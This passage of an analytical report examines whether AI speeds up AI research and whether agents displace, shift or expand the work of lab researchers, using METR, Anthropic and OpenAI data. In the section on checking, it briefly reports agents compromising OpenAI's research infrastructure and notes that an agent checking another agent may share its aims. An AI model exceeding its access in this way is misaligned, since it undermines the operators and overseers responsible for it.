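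The threshold is just as uncertain. The same paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. Other corrections raise the threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some new methods look better partly because laboratories test them in ever larger runs. In an invented example, new algorithms seem to make training 3.3 times as efficient, but only 2.5 times if compute is held constant. This would cut the return to research by about a quarter and raise the threshold to 20%. Davidson considers that a small effect, but it is large enough to matter when the estimates are this close to the threshold.

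Even a loop that passes the threshold could drop below it again. With $r = -0.4$ and $a = 0.5$, a 1% increase in labour raises the speed of progress by 0.5% today, but would raise it by only 0.28% after labour had grown tenfold and 0.06% after it had grown a thousandfold. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes another way the loop could stall, comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. Two of the economists who wrote the larger paper nevertheless write for METR (2026) that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

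Forecasts vary accordingly. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa described in METR's *Notes* a simple model that predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. After METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Kwa and Clark were forecasting automation, which could arrive when they expect even if AI researchers then have to wait for chips. Cotra's extrapolation requires each speed-up to produce the next, which a low elasticity of substitution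 between labour and compute would prevent.

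## Is AI reducing researchers' work, or changing it?

AI has clearly changed researchers' work, but there is little sign so far that it has reduced the amount of work. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI write less code, run more experiments, and spend more time directing agents and checking the agents' output. As with chip engineers, AI could displace researchers, shift them to other tasks, or let laboratories take on so much extra work that they hire more people. The evidence is much better on tasks than on jobs. Most of it comes from those two companies, which sell the tools, and the findings may not apply to Google DeepMind.

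### Where people's time now goes

Writing code has changed the most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Taken literally, these figures mean that the code not attributed to Claude could be up to $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$ times an engineer's total output in 2024. But that code includes machine-generated files and some code that Claude wrote, so we can't tell how much people still write by hand.

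Agents also help run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's compute had grown too, so agents don't account for the whole increase. They seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting, since researchers post fewer requests for technical support and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, though this figure measures how long they ran rather than how much they achieved.

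People still make most of the choices about what to try. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That is weak evidence, because a decision to run an experiment takes far fewer words than the code for it. Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models each session up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025.

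On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share $p$ of researchers' decisions are wrong turns, the model makes the better choice more than half the time only when

$$0.64p + 0.20(1-p) > 0.5,$$

or when $p$ is above 68%. Researchers presumably do better than that, so it would be a mistake to let the model make every decision. It could still be useful as a second opinion.

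People spend a growing part of their time checking AI's work. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. At OpenAI, agents sometimes complete tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but in more than half of these successes someone has to intervene at least once. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are also worse than experts at judging whether a result is significant. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance.

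Neither company's account breaks down researchers' hours, so the shift towards steering and checking is an inference from these separate signs.

### Work that nobody would have done

The best evidence that AI expands the work comes from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't otherwise have happened, including interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand.

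Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked about work that no one would have done without Claude, which excludes tasks a colleague would have picked up. Respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, the respondents' true average could be up to ten points higher or lower.

The same people said that they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done. If these percentages all refer to output, the new work made up $0.59 \times 0.27 \approx 16\%$ of everything they produced, which is $1.5 \times 16\% \approx 24\%$ of what they would have produced without Claude. Roughly half of the 50% gain was therefore work that nobody had considered worth doing by hand, and the rest was more of their usual work.

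Some of that work is probably worth little, since a laboratory that badly needed a dashboard would have paid someone to build it. But some of it is central to research. The team that trains Claude used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

People would have done the other 73% of the assisted work anyway, so AI probably did save labour there. Anthropic couldn't tell where the saved time went. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and some spent longer on tasks with Claude because they had to clean up its code. The answers weren't anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. AI agents in August 2025 were much weaker than today's, so these percentages have probably changed.

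### How much faster are researchers?

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and an experiment by METR gives good reason to doubt such estimates. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 of their own tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

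METR (2026) ran a new trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR calls the data unreliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

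A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, is consistent with this. It estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% for the whole sample. But no reanalysis can measure the speed-up on tasks that developers never submitted.

Speed can also rise much more than the value of the work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. We would expect this if people use AI for many quick tasks of modest value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed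 replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out researchers' productivity from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, productivity then rises by a factor of

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

A rough figure from METR's first trial is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same function. If that is right, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and the estimated productivity gain falls to about 2.1-fold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Research also depends on compute, so a 2.8-fold productivity gain would make research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, if its speed scales with labour to the power of 0.55.

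That is close to what METR estimated for Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration there. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both numbers depend on guesses, and METR's estimate of the pace drops from 2 to 1.4 times the old pace when it includes other companies' models.

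Anthropic has incentives to report both high and low estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. A high estimate helps it sell Claude Code, but a doubling of progress caused by AI is also a threshold in its risk assessments. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a public report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of that report, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible.

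### Are laboratories hiring fewer people?

A fall in headcount would be the clearest sign that AI is displacing researchers, but the available evidence on jobs is indirect. During its eleven-week investigation, METR reviewed Anthropic's staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors.

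METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. These findings fit a change or growth in researchers' work better than displacement. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that adverts for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising, but these cover far more ordinary programming jobs than research posts at AI laboratories, so they are weak evidence about researchers.

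As in chipmaking, headcount also depends on how much the work grows, and in AI research much of that growth depends on chips. Suppose a laboratory's compute triples, it runs three times as many experiments, and each researcher can handle 2.5 times as many as before. The laboratory needs $3/2.5 = 1.2$ times as many researchers. If compute and experiments grow by only half, it needs $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$ times as many. A laboratory with plenty of new chips could therefore hire researchers while another with the same AI tools but fewer new chips lays them off.

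### Agents can take over the remaining tasks

OPC software left engineers to write recipes, calibrate models and judge failures, so more masks meant more jobs. General AI agents have no such fixed limit on the tasks they can take over. If faster coding leaves a laboratory with too much code to review, the laboratory can assign more agents to review it. This is the strongest reason to think the history of chip engineers' jobs may be a poor guide to researchers' jobs.

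To see how much this matters, let $s$ be the share of the work that only people can do. The headcount formula for chip engineers then becomes

$$H = \frac{sW}{P}.$$

Growth in the work protects jobs only if people keep a large enough share of it. Suppose the work $W$ grows twentyfold while each person's productivity $P$ stays the same. The laboratory needs as many people as before if their share of the work, $s$, falls from 100% to 5%, but only a fifth as many if it falls to 1%.

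Agents have already started doing work that earlier tools left to people. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another copy of Claude decided which attempts counted as successes.

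Agents have also run a whole research project, designing every experiment. Anthropic had them study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, but they worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. People also chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

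Anthropic argues that researchers may not be needed to choose problems for much longer. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well, and that models may learn research taste too. OpenAI says it has already built an automated "research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Both companies benefit from making their products sound capable, but their measurements do show agents taking on harder work. Chipmaking may be changing in the same way, since Synopsys has designed agents to calibrate lithography models. If these agents work, even OPC may stop creating jobs as it grows.

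### Will checking and responsibility stay with people?

One reply is that people will still have to check the agents and take responsibility for what the agents do. A second agent can catch many mistakes, but it may share the first one's blind spots or aims. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. The agents had created work for people, who had to decide when training could continue and rearrange their research to fit the new restrictions.

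This reply is convincing for now, but some kinds of work could remain for people even as the number of jobs falls. One Anthropic engineer expected to be accountable for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". If each person answered for 100, a laboratory could keep someone accountable for everything with very few people. Checking work takes more time than being accountable for it, so it should preserve more jobs. But if checking slows everything else down, a laboratory has a strong incentive to automate it or do less of it. People may also become worse at checking. Some of Anthropic's engineers worried that they were losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude.

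### What would distinguish the possibilities

Over the next few years, changes in headcount and in how people spend their time should make the three hypotheses easier to tell apart:

| | Researchers and engineers employed | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Fewer, even while compute and the number of projects grow | Fall for coding, choosing and checking |
| Shift in tasks | About the same number | Fall for coding and rise by a similar amount for choosing and checking |
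| Growth | More, along with more projects | Fall per experiment but rise in total |

It would be particularly useful to know what share of their time researchers spend coding. In Kwa's model, an eightfold rise in code implies that this share fell from 50% to about 17% if coding is a poor substitute for the rest of the job, or rose to about 83% if it is a good substitute. A laboratory could learn which is closer to the truth by having staff record how they spend their hours for a few weeks.

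Code review is an early test of whether agents can take over the tasks that automation leaves to people. If human review hours per change fall and serious bugs don't become more common, agents are taking over reviewing, which their own output had put in short supply. AI research is repeating what happened in OPC if total review hours keep growing and labs hire people to do the reviewing.

A fall in hiring alone wouldn't show that AI had displaced anyone, because a laboratory might also hire less when investment falls or chips arrive late. Comparing staff numbers with compute and the number of active projects would help separate these causes. Counting junior posts separately would also help. Senior staff at Anthropic said in 2025 that junior colleagues were already taking their questions to Claude, so a laboratory could stop hiring beginners well before its total headcount fell.
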